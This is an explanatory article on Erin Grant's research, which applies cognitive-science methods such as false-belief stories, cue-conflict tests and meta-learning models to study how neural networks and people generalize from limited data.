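# Erin Grant's research comparing how humans and neural networks learn

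## Why Grant studies neural networks with the methods of cognitive science

Erin Grant is a computer scientist and cognitive scientist who studies how people and artificial neural networks learn. She examines networks with methods that psychologists developed to study the human mind. She earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022, then worked at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London and at New York University. According to her university page, *Erin Grant*, she is now an assistant professor of psychology and computing science at the University of Alberta and a fellow of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii).

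Grant (2022) makes her fullest case for the approach in her doctoral dissertation, *Cognitive analyses of machine learning systems*. She argues that computer scientists now share a problem with psychologists, because both study a system whose answers they can observe but whose workings they cannot follow. The six research chapters report joint work, and her advisor, the psychologist Thomas Griffiths, coauthored all six. Grant is the sole author of the introduction and conclusion, which present the general argument.

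### What the data leave open

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units with weighted connections between them. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it, scaled by the weights, and passes on a result. The weights are the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of them. Training usually starts from random parameters. The training program feeds in examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and changes each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times, and no programmer writes the rule that the network ends up following. Each input produces a pattern of activity across the units, which researchers call a representation of that input.

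Training teaches a network what to do with the training examples, but it doesn't determine what the network does with anything else. A chapter that Grant wrote with Ishita Dasgupta and Griffiths gives an example. A learner sees a green diamond labeled "dax" and a purple circle labeled "fep", and then sees a green circle. The first two objects fit both a rule that color determines the label and a rule that shape does, but the green circle is a dax under the color rule and a fep under the shape rule.

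Besides the color rule and the shape rule, two other rules fit both examples: "a dax is anything both green and diamond-shaped" and "a dax is anything either green or diamond-shaped". Two colors and two shapes make four possible objects, which can be labeled in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and the two examples rule out all but these four. Two of the four rules make the green circle a dax and two make it a fep, so counting the rules gives a tie. More data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Objects with ten two-valued features come in 1,024 kinds, and a learner that has seen 1,000 of them with their labels still has 2²⁴ possible labelings left, or nearly 17 million. For any kind it hasn't seen, exactly half of those labelings give each answer.

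Grant calls this underdetermination, meaning that many different rules fit the same observed data but disagree about new cases. A learner extrapolates when it makes decisions about cases unlike those it was trained on, and its inductive bias is everything other than the data that determines how it extrapolates. In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell showed that a machine learner with no inductive bias cannot generalize. People have inductive biases too. They tend to extend a new word to things of the same shape, so most would call the green circle a fep.

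Some statistical models state their inductive bias openly. A Bayesian model begins with a prior distribution, the probabilities given to hypotheses before the data are seen, and updates it by the formula

P(rule | data) ∝ P(data | rule) × P(rule).

Suppose the prior weights the shape rule, the color rule and the two other rules in the ratio 12:6:1:1. All four rules predict both observed labels with certainty, so the data don't change the ratio. The model then gives a probability of 13/20, or 65 percent, that the green circle is a fep, and this leaning comes entirely from the prior.

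A neural network contains no such list to read. Grant points to research that found that a network's architecture (the arrangement of its units), initial parameters, training procedure and number of parameters all systematically affect how it extrapolates. A designer can build in a bias unintentionally and not know afterward what it is.

### The argument of the dissertation

Grant points out that engineers often do not know what a change to a neural network's design will do until the system is in use. She attributes this to a lack of design principles, and she doubts that anyone will find a single set of them. Training sets a network's parameters through a long series of small corrections, each of which depends on the data, and she thinks the result is unlikely to have a simple mathematical description. Existing theories are precise because they make simplifying assumptions, such as a narrow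 class of networks or a particular structure in the data, and other researchers have already found gaps in the promising ones.

This is a forecast, and gaps in present theories do not prove that later ones will fail. But the argument requires only that no adequate theory exists now and that people already depend on the systems.

Two networks can agree on every observed case and still disagree about a patient unlike any in the records. Because of this underdetermination, good results on familiar data are weak evidence that a network will work on new data. Grant thinks underdetermination causes many of the failures that appear when machine learning moves from research benchmarks to medicine, finance and policing. She also connects the problem to older questions about human knowledge. Plato asked how an uneducated boy could learn geometry, Bertrand Russell asked how people know so much from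 such brief contact with the world, and Noam Chomsky asked how children acquire a grammar from the limited speech they hear.

That history matters because psychologists had to work under the same conditions. They could not look up a child's inductive bias, so they designed cases for which rival hypotheses predict different answers and recorded the children's responses. Such tests, including the green circle, are called behavioral probes. They also work on machines because they require only that the hypotheses make different predictions. Grant also notes that the two fields share much of their ancestry. The precursors of today's networks began as explicit models of cognitive processes, and ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark behind the surge of interest in deep learning, takes its categories from a database of how human vocabulary organizes concepts. These shared origins make it natural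 to use psychology's methods on networks, but would not be enough to justify doing so.

A researcher with a method must still choose what to test, because the possible extrapolations are endless. Grant points out that "out of distribution", machine-learning researchers' term for unfamiliar data, means nothing until someone has assumed which differences count. Human behavior can also guide the choice of tests. Many tasks for these systems are ones that people also do, or that involve dealing with people, and psychologists have already identified characteristic ways of handling some of them. The chapter on the false-belief task, which tests whether a child understands that someone else can be mistaken, takes its scenario from this work in psychology. An average accuracy score would not show whether a system had solved such a problem by tracking what each person in the story knows or by using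 a shortcut.

Grant asks what researchers should analyze in a machine learning system and how they should analyze it. She proposes analyzing extrapolations for which a human pattern is known. The method has to go beyond probes, because a probe detects only a bias that somebody has already thought of. She therefore proposes studying a whole family of networks. The researcher trains many networks of one design from different random starting parameters, collects their predictions, and fits a simpler statistical model whose prior distribution reproduces them. Because the networks differ only in their starting parameters, whatever their extrapolations have in common must come from the design and data they share. Michael Li, Grant and Griffiths tried this on fairly simple networks that predict numerical values, and they acknowledge that extending it to other architectures and tasks would be hard.

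### Opening the network, and the choice of a human standard

Researchers can inspect every parameter of a neural network, but not every connection in a child's brain. It is fair to ask why anyone would give up that advantage and study a network without looking inside it.

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths reply that the behavioral approach "makes no assumptions about the model". A method that reads a particular kind of internal unit works only on systems that have such units. The dax-and-fep test requires only answers, so a researcher can give it to two networks with different architectures, a statistical model with no units, and a person, and compare the results directly. This is a strong reason to use the behavioral approach in research that compares humans with machines.

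Another reason is limited access to the networks. *Bayes in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (Griffiths, Zhu, Grant and McCoy, 2024) recommends Bayesian methods for large, opaque networks whose training data are proprietary. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which has Griffiths as senior author but was not co-written by Grant, extends this argument. Many leading companies release neither the parameters nor the training data of their systems, so outsiders can often study only the systems' behavior. The argument from access is weaker than the one from comparability because it doesn't apply to the companies' own staff or to models whose parameters anyone can download.

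Behavior can still reveal a surprising amount about a network. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment on GPT-4, now an old model. Because GPT-4 had been trained to predict the next piece of text, the researchers expected it to do better when the correct answer was a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness is irrelevant. When they asked it to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 percent of the time if the answer was 30, but 17 percent of the time if the answer was 29, which appears less often in writing. The researchers could predict and find this difference without examining the network's internals. But the result does not identify the internal steps that produce the error, and Ku and colleagues also warn that a failure may reflect the wording of a question more than a missing ability.

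In her dissertation's conclusion, Grant acknowledges that behavioral methods give up detailed knowledge of a system's design and representations, along with the chance to disturb one part of a network and watch the effect. She recommends work closer to neuroscience as a complement. So the objection holds against relying on behavior alone, which she does not propose.

Using human behavior as a standard is harder to defend, because people are often wrong, and a test that rewarded resemblance to humans would reward models for making the same errors. Ku and colleagues note that people more readily accept a logical argument as valid when they agree with its conclusion, and that language models do too. People also assign probabilities to related events that don't add up as they should, and GPT-4's probabilities failed in similar ways.

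The dissertation offers a partial answer. The chapter with Dasgupta and Griffiths uses the human pattern as a reference point for describing a system, and treats the right behavior as dependent on the task. Rule-based generalization, which decides by the fewest features that separate the categories, handles new combinations of familiar features well but can get rare exceptions wrong. Exemplar-based generalization, which decides by overall similarity to remembered examples, has roughly the opposite strengths. Psychologists have found both in people, so the goal of imitating humans would not determine which one a network should use. Elsewhere, though, Grant writes of machine learning systems' failure to approach human standards, and suggests that richer records of human behavior could become an explicit training goal. Treating human behavior as a target, rather than a reference point, requires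 a separate argument for each task that the human way is better. Tests chosen from human psychology may also miss a bias that no person has and that no psychologist would think to look for. The study of whole families of networks is partly a response to this problem.

### From reliable machines to human minds

In 2022 Grant presented the work mainly as a way to achieve machine learning systems that people can predict and rely on. Grant also intended it to help scientists who use neural networks as models, but this was not yet the main goal.

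In February 2025, Grant gave a talk at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, titled *From mechanisms to cognition in neural networks*. In the abstract, Grant (2025) observed that networks with quite generic training goals now show abilities once thought uniquely human, such as analogical reasoning and learning from a few examples. Studying these networks might therefore reveal how such abilities can arise from experience. But the abilities emerge from an interplay of architecture, learning algorithm and training data that researchers struggle to interpret. This limits the networks' usefulness as scientific models of cognition, because a simulation that nobody understands does little to explain the mind it imitates. Grant proposed connecting the high-level properties of networks with their low-level mechanisms, and gave two examples: a Bayesian reading of meta-learning,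 which is training on many tasks so that a new one takes little data, and an account of how sparse representations, in which only a few units are active at a time, develop during training.

"Primarily, my interest is in explaining human cognition," Grant told Amii in June 2026 (Amii, 2026). She described having networks perform tasks such as language use, planning and reasoning, examining their solutions, and then asking whether similar processes occur in people.

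The dissertation uses knowledge of human behavior to help understand networks, but in the later statements Grant uses networks to suggest how the human mind might work. This second use is more demanding because underdetermination applies to scientists too. Even if a network and a person give the same answers, many different mechanisms could produce the answers in each, and Grant's later work with Lukas Braun and Andrew Saxe raises doubts about whether comparing representations can settle the matter. She told Amii that she hopes to work with more neuroscientists to find out whether the solutions in artificial networks have counterparts in natural ones, and where they differ.

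It is uncertain how far Grant's interests changed. Her emphasis may differ between a computer science dissertation, a colloquium abstract and an interview with a research institute because each calls for a different one. She also studied human cognition before the dissertation. The two earliest papers on her list of publications, from 2015 and 2016, model how people extend a newly learned word to new objects.

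Grant has continued to hope that her research will improve AI. Her university page lists "more robust and transparent artificial intelligence" as a goal alongside understanding biological intelligence, and so does *Erin Grant*, a profile by CIFAR, the Canadian research organization that funds her chair. Her dissertation explains how understanding biological intelligence could lead to better AI. Inductive bias governs extrapolation, so an engineer who can set a system's bias can often guarantee how it will behave on new cases. Engineers already do this for some systems, for instance by building the relations between objects into a network's structure. But in a large modern system, many influences on extrapolation were never chosen deliberately, and a guarantee would require knowing which design decision causes which bias. In 2022 Grant listed that causal understanding as future work.

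## Behavioral tests borrowed from psychology

### Where Sally will look for the milk

Children take several years to understand that other people can be mistaken. Psychologists test for this with a short story. Sally puts milk in the pantry and leaves the kitchen, and while she is away Anne moves the milk to the fridge. Psychologists then ask the child where Sally will look for the milk. Most three-year-olds pick the fridge, while most older children pick the pantry because they can distinguish what Sally believes from what they know. Psychologists call this capacity to reason about what people know, want and believe a theory of mind.

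The second chapter of Grant's dissertation is a 2017 study in which she, Aida Nematzadeh and Griffiths gave written versions of the story to a memory network, at that time a recent design for answering questions about short texts. A memory network stores each sentence as a list of numbers. When a question arrives, it scores every stored sentence by how well it matches the question and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

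weight of sentence i = exp(u · mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u · mⱼ)

Here u encodes the question and mᵢ encodes sentence i. The network uses these weights to sum a second set of sentence encodings, then combines the sum with the question to produce an answer. The design does not separate what Sally knows from what the story states.

The researchers trained networks on three kinds of story. Some stated a character's belief and asked what she did, some described actions and asked what she believed, and some left the belief unstated and asked what she did, as in the children's test. Each network was trained on one kind, on the first two, or on all three. For each of these five options, none, half or all of the stories involved a false belief, which made 15 training conditions. The researchers then tested every network on the false-belief story and on a control in which Sally stays in the kitchen while Anne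 moves the milk, so the right answer is the fridge.

Networks trained only on stated beliefs got the false-belief story right and the control wrong. Their training stories contained sentences like "Sally believes the milk is in the pantry", and they seem to have learned to find the sentence that mentions Sally and a container and answer with that container. This shortcut works in the false-belief story, where the sentence is "Sally placed the milk in the pantry", but gives the wrong answer in the control, which contains the same sentence. Without the control, the researchers could easily have concluded that these networks had a theory of mind.

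Training on stories with the same form as the tests, half with false beliefs and half with true ones, helped surprisingly little. Median accuracy was about 55 percent on each test, hardly better than picking one of the story's two containers at random.

The researchers then gave the network a separate memory for each character, plus one for an observer who sees everything. Sally's memory held only sentences about events she had witnessed. After training on all three kinds of story, this version was nearly perfect on both tests. It drew mainly on Sally's memory in the false-belief story, but used the memories about equally in the control because they all held the same sentences.

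However, the researchers labeled every sentence with the characters who could observe it. The network, unlike a child, therefore didn't have to work out that someone who has left the room won't see what happens there. It only had to learn whose memory to consult. The result is good evidence that the original network failed partly because it mixed up different characters' information, but it is no evidence that a network could separate that information without the labels.

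*Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up that Grant coauthored, made the test harder to pass by luck. It added questions about where the milk really was, where it had been at the start, and where Anne thought Sally would look. The harder of its two datasets ran several stories together. The researchers tested four network designs and required more than 95 percent accuracy across the whole set of tasks. All four reached that threshold on single stories, but none did on the harder dataset.

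Overall scores did not show how uneven the failures were. The network with separate memories answered 91.11 percent of the harder questions correctly, but in false-belief stories it was right only 56.4 percent of the time about where Sally would look. It scored 92.5 percent on where Anne thought Sally would look, a question that people find more difficult and children can answer at six or seven.

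The original memory network showed a similar reversal on single stories, and Nematzadeh and colleagues traced it to the dataset. In one kind of story, Sally stays away. In another, she comes back after Anne has left and sees the milk in its new place. The correct answer about Sally differs between the two, while the correct answer about Anne's belief is the same in both. When the researchers gave the question about Sally the same answer in both kinds of story, even though it was wrong for one of them, the network's median accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. The network had struggled because of the pattern of answers rather than how much reasoning a question requires of a person.

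Cutting the original network's memory from 50 sentences to 10 raised its accuracy on the hardest question from 5.1 percent to 97.5 percent. This success was even more misleading than the previous one, because the smaller memory held two stories at most and so left out most of the distracting material.

These small networks learned from artificial stories, so their scores don't show what today's large language models can do. *Mind Your Theory* (2024), a paper on theory of mind in language models, still cites the 2018 dataset, alongside a paper whose title suggests that theory of mind "may have spontaneously emerged" in such models and another on how robust the ability is. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) examines how to run such tests.

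The early studies are still relevant to that work. A large language model's training text almost certainly includes the Sally and Anne story, so a correct answer to the standard version could be recall. Altered stories and controls help rule that out. Nematzadeh and her coauthors had already warned that success on toy tasks like theirs would not be enough to show that a model can reason.

### Following a rule or going by resemblance

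In the dax-and-fep example, a learner's label for the green circle shows whether it prefers color or shape, but not whether it relies on one feature or on overall resemblance. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021), Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths separated these two biases by changing the training objects and keeping the green circle as the test. Color always determines the correct label, and shape is a distractor. The table gives the expected answers of a learner that finds color and shape equally easy.

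| Condition | Training objects | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Either | Either |
| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | Dax | Either |

In the zero-shot condition, the learner has never seen a circle. The training objects differ only in color, and color is the only feature the green circle shares with any of them, so both rule-based and exemplar-based learners choose "dax". Partial exposure adds a purple circle, labeled "fep". A rule-based learner takes this as confirmation that shape doesn't matter, since feps now come in both shapes. An exemplar-based learner now has a tie, because the green circle resembles the dax in color and the new fep in shape.

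The researchers turned these contrasts into two measures. Accuracy here means the share of correct answers on the combination missing from training:

feature-level bias = cue-conflict accuracy − 0.5

exemplar bias = zero-shot accuracy − partial-exposure accuracy

A negative feature-level bias means the learner favors the distractor. An exemplar bias of zero indicates rule-based generalization. To check the measure of exemplar bias, the researchers used points on a plane to test statistical models whose behavior they knew in advance. A simple linear model, which is rule-based by construction, scored zero. A model that works by similarity to stored examples scored high, and small neural networks fell in between.

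They then tried the method on film reviews. The task was to tell positive reviews from negative, and the distractor was the word "film", which appears in about half the reviews and is equally common in both kinds. When the missing combination is a positive review containing "film", every negative training review in the cue-conflict condition contains the word and no positive one does. The network's accuracy on the missing combination was 19.7 percent, a feature-level bias of about −0.3, so it had mostly learned to classify by the word.

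Accuracy was 84 percent when none of the training reviews contained "film" (the zero-shot condition). It fell to 30.1 percent when half the negative reviews contained the word, so the exemplar bias was 0.84 − 0.301, or about 0.54. Both conditions used the same number of training reviews. The rule that worked in the zero-shot condition would also have worked for the new reviews, but the network learned a different one.

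Face photographs gave a similar result. In a collection of celebrity photographs, few of the people labeled male are also labeled blond. A network trained to recognize men using photographs of blond women and dark-haired people of both sexes classified 60.22 percent of blond men correctly. When the researchers removed the blond women from the training data, accuracy on blond men rose to 75.12 percent. This is an exception to the usual advice to collect more varied data. However, both figures measure accuracy on blond men only, not whether the network became worse at classifying blond women.

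Partial exposure also makes the distractor a partial guide to the label, and a network might simply be picking up that correlation. If a is the share of feps that are circles, b the share of daxes that are circles, and m the average of the two, the correlation is

ρ = (a − b) / (2√(m(1 − m))).

Partial exposure has a = 0.5 and b = 0, so ρ is about 0.58. The researchers built a comparison set of face photographs with the same ρ (a = 0.825 and b = 0.25) and found accuracy close to the zero-shot level. The strength of the correlation alone therefore doesn't determine how a network extrapolates. The control is weaker evidence for exemplar bias in particular, because a quarter of the daxes are circles when b is 0.25, so the training data include the combination that partial exposure leaves out.

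No people took part in this study. Dasgupta and colleagues relied on earlier psychology research for evidence that people favor shape, chiefly a 1988 paper by Barbara Landau and colleagues, and stated that people typically call the green circle a dax after partial exposure. That may well be right for simple colored shapes, but nobody tested people on the film reviews or faces under the same three conditions. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence about how these networks extrapolate than about how they differ from people.

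The researchers also said that they could not yet tell which properties of a network produce either bias. Wider networks were more exemplar-based on the points in a plane, but size made no difference on the faces.

### Comparing errors and attention in human and machine vision

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021), which Grant and Griffiths coauthored, did include human answers. It compared people with one convolutional network and four vision transformers. A convolutional network applies the same small filters to every patch of an image, an arrangement inspired by the primate visual system. A vision transformer has no such built-in focus on neighboring parts of the image and learns which parts to combine. The test again used the cue-conflict design, with texture in place of color. Its images paired the shape of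 one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

Two observers who are usually right will agree often even if they have nothing else in common. A standard measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80 percent of the time, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Observed agreement of 0.84 would then give κ = 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. But kappa treats all wrong answers alike, so mistaking a car for a truck counts the same as mistaking it for a dog. Tuli and colleagues therefore also compared how errors were distributed, first over the 16 object categories and then over all 240 ways of mistaking one category for another.

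The vision transformers were closer to people on kappa and on which categories they got wrong. They also had a stronger shape bias: of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, a larger share matched the shape. The convolutional network, however, was closer to people on the 240 specific confusions. Further training on images altered by changes such as blur and color distortion strengthened the shape bias of both kinds of network but made the convolutional network's errors less like human ones. Judged by shape bias alone, the convolutional network would have seemed more human after this training.

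Later work casts doubt on the images themselves. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes or textures in such images. The participants agreed much less about the textures (0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about the shapes (0.73). Convolutional networks choosing from their full set of labels identified 4 percent of the shapes and 21 percent of the textures.

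The usual shape-bias score has a separate flaw, because it is a ratio. As Kim and colleagues point out, a network that recognizes 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80 and 20 percent. The score may rise only because the network has become worse at recognizing textures.

The human side of the comparison has problems too. According to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), people in the original experiments answered by choosing an icon, which may have nudged them toward shape, while texture filled so much of each image that it pushed the networks toward texture. Even a perfect conflict image shows only which cue determines the answer when shape and texture disagree. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) distinguishes this from how much a network depends on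 each cue in ordinary pictures, where the two usually agree. Tuli's team used these conflict images for both the shape-bias scores and the error comparisons, so their 2021 ranking of the two designs is provisional.

In *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021), including Grant, asked whether people and networks use the same parts of an image. The whole project included 79 new experiments with 7,810 participants. For 25 images, the researchers mapped the important regions in six ways. Three maps came from tasks in which participants rated how recognizable small patches were, judged whether a dot had moved, or reproduced a dot's position from memory. The other three came from published eye-tracking records of three viewing tasks. Correlations between the six human maps ranged from 0.14 to 0.86, so the researchers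 also computed a single map of what they had in common.

For the networks, the researchers calculated which pixels most affected the output. Most of these calculations require access to the network's internals, so they go beyond a behavioral test. The network map closest to the shared human map, with a correlation of 0.71, came from AlexNet, an early and fairly simple convolutional network. The researchers also tested whether the overlap mattered for recognition. People classified images more easily through masks based on the networks' maps than through control masks, and masks based on the human maps also affected the networks' performance.

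The method of calculating the map accounted for 35.9 percent of the variation in how well networks matched people, and the network's architecture for 25.3 percent. The same network can therefore correlate more or less strongly with people depending on how researchers compute its map.

In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026), Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues built four captioning systems by combining two kinds of image-processing network, convolutional or transformer, with two kinds of caption-writing network. They also recorded the gaze of 49 people who described the same 200 images, and set the ceiling at how well one person's gaze predicts another's. Systems with convolutional image processing came 6 to 17 percentage points closer to the ceiling than those with vision transformers, the opposite of the 2021 ranking by kappa.

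The caption-writing part mattered more. With an older design that carries a running summary from word to word, the systems reached 81 to 89 percent of the ceiling for matching where people look, against 47 to 74 percent with a transformer. But when the task changed from describing a scene to saying what a person in it was paying attention to, Christian and colleagues found that the older design shifted its attention less than people shifted their gaze, while the transformer shifted its attention more than people did.

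## Statistical models of learning to learn

A behavioral probe can show a learner's inductive biases without showing their source. In a Bayesian model, these biases come from the prior distribution, which the researcher often specifies by hand. People presumably get some of their biases from experience, by learning many things and carrying over what they have in common. Psychologists and computer scientists built separate models of this process, and some of Grant's best-known work connects them.

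### A prior learned from many tasks

Suppose someone opens ten bags of marbles and finds that each bag holds a single color, though the color differs from bag to bag. If they then draw one blue marble from an eleventh bag, they can predict that the rest of that bag is blue. The first ten bags showed that marbles in the same bag share a color, though they gave no information about which color the eleventh bag would hold.

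A hierarchical Bayesian model makes this kind of inference formally. Each task j (here, a bag) has its own parameters φⱼ (its mix of colors), and all the tasks share one prior, whose shape depends on settings called θ. The model scores each possible θ by the probability it gives to the data from all the tasks together:

p(data | θ) = Πⱼ ∫ p(dataⱼ | φⱼ) p(φⱼ | θ) dφⱼ

The integral averages over every possible value of a task's parameters, weighted by the prior. Choosing the θ with the highest score is called empirical Bayes, because the prior is estimated from the data. When a new task arrives, the model combines this learned prior with the new data using Bayes' rule. But computing the integral is rarely feasible for a neural network with many parameters.

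Computer scientists approached the same problem through meta-learning, or training on many tasks. In 2017 Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which trains a network's starting parameters, θ. For each task, the program copies the network, trains the copy for one or a few steps on a handful of examples, and measures its error on other examples from the same task. It then discards the copy and adjusts θ to reduce the error that remains after those steps. After many tasks, a few steps from θ are enough to solve a new task of the same kind, although the procedure contains no explicit prior.

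### Why stopping early acts as a prior

Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, showed that MAML estimates the shared prior of a hierarchical Bayesian model. A few training steps can't move the parameters far from their starting values, θ, so the result is a compromise between fitting the new data and staying near θ, much as a Bayesian estimate is a compromise between the data and the prior.

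A model with one parameter shows how this works. Let y = φx, with a single data point x = 1, y = 2, and start from θ = 0 with a step size of 0.5. Each training step is then

φ ← φ − 0.5(φ − 2).

The first step takes φ from 0 to 1, and the second takes it to 1.5. If a Bayesian model's prior for φ is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance v, and the model assumes that the data contain noise with variance 1, its best estimate of φ is 2v/(v + 1). This equals 1 when v = 1 and 1.5 when v = 3.

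| Training steps | φ | Variance of the matching prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 7 |

A prior with a small variance is strong and keeps φ close to 0, so taking fewer steps acts like a stronger prior. With unlimited steps, φ approaches 2, the value that fits the data perfectly, and the starting point no longer matters.

The match is exact for linear regression with squared error, which includes this example, but the implied prior depends on the step size and the inputs as well as the number of steps. If the data point were x = 0.5, y = 1, which φ = 2 also fits perfectly, one step would match a prior variance of about 0.57 instead of 1. MAML also uses a single best value of φ for each task, whereas the full hierarchical calculation would average over all possible values.

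For an ordinary neural network, the connection is an interpretation. Stopping early still keeps the parameters near θ, and Grant and colleagues describe the result as a peak of an "implicit posterior", the distribution that would follow from some unstated prior. But that prior has no general formula, and the peak may not be the highest one.

The interpretation suggested an improvement to MAML. The researchers replaced the single best value with a rough average over nearby values, using a bell-curve approximation. They tested this extension on miniImageNet, a standard benchmark at the time, in which a network sees one picture from each of five unfamiliar categories and must sort new pictures into them. MAML was right 48.70 percent of the time and the extension 49.40 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals, about 1.8 points either way, mostly overlap, and the extension took nine hours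 to train, compared with five for MAML. The result is now mainly of historical interest, and the mathematical link has mattered much more.

MAML also uses one starting point for every task, but training on unrelated tasks can make learning worse. In 2019, Ghassen Jerfel, Grant, Griffiths and Katherine Heller addressed this by using a mixture of starting points, one for each group of related tasks.

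### Learning what counts as a fruit

In another 2019 study, which became the fifth chapter of the dissertation, Grant, Joshua Peterson and Griffiths used MAML to model how people learn concepts from a few examples. They first recruited 900 people online. In each of eight trials, participants saw five photographs of one concept, which could be narrow (all black currants), intermediate (various currants) or broad (various fruits). They then chose other examples of the concept from 24 more photographs, 16 of which were unrelated.

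After seeing narrow examples, people mostly chose close matches, and they chose matches less often at each broader level. As the examples became more varied, people extended the concept further, and after broad examples they chose the three kinds of match at similar rates.

The researchers then used MAML to train two versions of a convolutional network, one on concepts from every level of the hierarchy that organizes the ImageNet photographs and the other on only the narrowest categories. Neither version received the hierarchy itself, and the broad categories in the human experiment were new to both.

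The network trained on concepts at every level widened its concepts as the examples became more varied, much as people did. The other network generalized the same way whatever examples it was given. Both had the same design and training method, which is good evidence that the first network acquired its bias from the range of concepts it was trained on. After narrow examples, however, it accepted more photographs from the broadest category than people did. The researchers also rescaled its scores within each condition, setting unrelated photographs to zero, so the comparison covers only the relative pattern of scores.

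Like the participants, the network received only positive examples of each new concept. But its meta-training had also used negative examples. After each copy of the network had trained on positive examples, the program measured that copy's error on a mixture of members and non-members. The network therefore had a great deal of feedback about the boundaries of earlier concepts before it was tested on new ones. The study shows that such feedback can help with learning new concepts, but it doesn't show that a learner could acquire the bias from positive examples alone.

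### Giving a network a bias toward certain languages

Meta-learning can also give a network a bias that researchers choose in advance. In *Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning*, McCoy, Grant and colleagues (2020) did this for syllable structure. They used a theory in which every language has the same four preferences but ranks them differently. Syllables should begin with a consonant, they should not end with one, and speakers should neither add sounds nor delete them. If a language ranks the ban on final consonants above the ban on deletion, "kep" may become "ke". If it ranks the bans on adding and deleting sounds above the ban on final consonants, "kep" stays as it is.

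The researchers generated 20,000 artificial languages from these rules and meta-trained the network on them. They then gave it 100 examples from each of 1,000 new languages. It produced exactly the right output for 98.8 percent of new words, compared with 6.5 percent for the same network starting from random parameters.

Since nobody can read a bias from the starting parameters, McCoy and colleagues tested for it through behavior. They made languages with no consistent ranking and counted how many examples the network needed to learn them. By this measure, languages with a consistent ranking were 97.1 times easier for the meta-trained network, but only 3.6 times easier for the random one. The meta-trained network could also handle sounds missing from a language's examples, because it had learned during meta-training which were consonants and which were vowels. However, its accuracy was only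 59 percent on words of six sounds, one more than the longest words in meta-training.

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, started from an explicit Bayesian model. Its prior covered formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, and favored languages with short definitions. They sampled languages from this prior and used them to meta-train a recurrent network, which reads a string symbol by symbol and carries information forward. They then tested the network on 56 other languages. A standard network needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner designed for these languages, while the meta-trained network came close to the Bayesian learner. The meta-trained network could also train on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken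 to children, far more than the Bayesian learner could process. The journal version, McCoy and Griffiths (2025), appeared in *Nature Communications*.

Two later papers question whether the network acquired the intended prior. The 2018 result implies that MAML learns a prior, but Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) point out in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* that it doesn't guarantee this is the prior that generated the training tasks. They meta-trained networks on 5,000 formal languages, sampling mostly simple ones for some networks and mostly complex ones for others. If the networks had learned to prefer the kind of language they mostly saw, those trained on complex languages should have generalized worse. For example, a learner that prefers complexity might conclude from "a, aa, aaa" that the language contains only those three strings. But the two groups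 generalized equally well.

Meta-training on even a single language could help as much as meta-training on 5,000, provided that learning the language required something useful such as counting. Networks whose design prevents them from counting precisely gained nothing from meta-training. Goodale and colleagues conclude that meta-training builds reusable mechanisms, such as counters, into the starting parameters. They did not look inside the networks for counters, so this explanation rests on indirect evidence. A ready-made counter would still be an inductive bias, but not the preference for short definitions that McCoy and Griffiths wanted to transfer.

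Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, trained one of the published networks for longer on each test language. Its predictions for the training strings kept improving while those for new strings got worse. They also tested it on strings of n A's followed by n B's. After 1,000 examples, in which n was at most 16, the network had a perfect score on McCoy and Griffiths's measure, which covers only the 25 most frequent strings. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to n = 38. The Bayesian learner had found the rule, which works for any n.

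The decline with longer training doesn't contradict the 2018 result, because stopping early creates the prior there. The more serious problem is that McCoy and Griffiths set the length of training themselves, and, as Well and colleagues note, nothing in MAML ensures that this length produces the intended prior. Meta-training clearly gives these networks useful biases, but there is much weaker evidence that a researcher can write down a prior and transfer it faithfully.

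### Whether children learn this way

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), a survey by Marcel Binz and colleagues, presents the syllable study as a convenient way to build chosen biases into a model, because the researcher only has to change the mix of languages. The study does not explain how people acquire their biases, since a child learns one language or a few, not 20,000. One could treat meta-training as a stand-in for evolution, but McCoy and Griffiths do not claim this and use it only to give a network the biases they have chosen.

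Concepts are a more plausible case, because children do learn thousands of them, and each could help with the next. MAML is still an odd model of how they do this. It discards what the copy learned about each task and keeps only the adjusted starting point, whereas a child who learns what a currant is remembers it.

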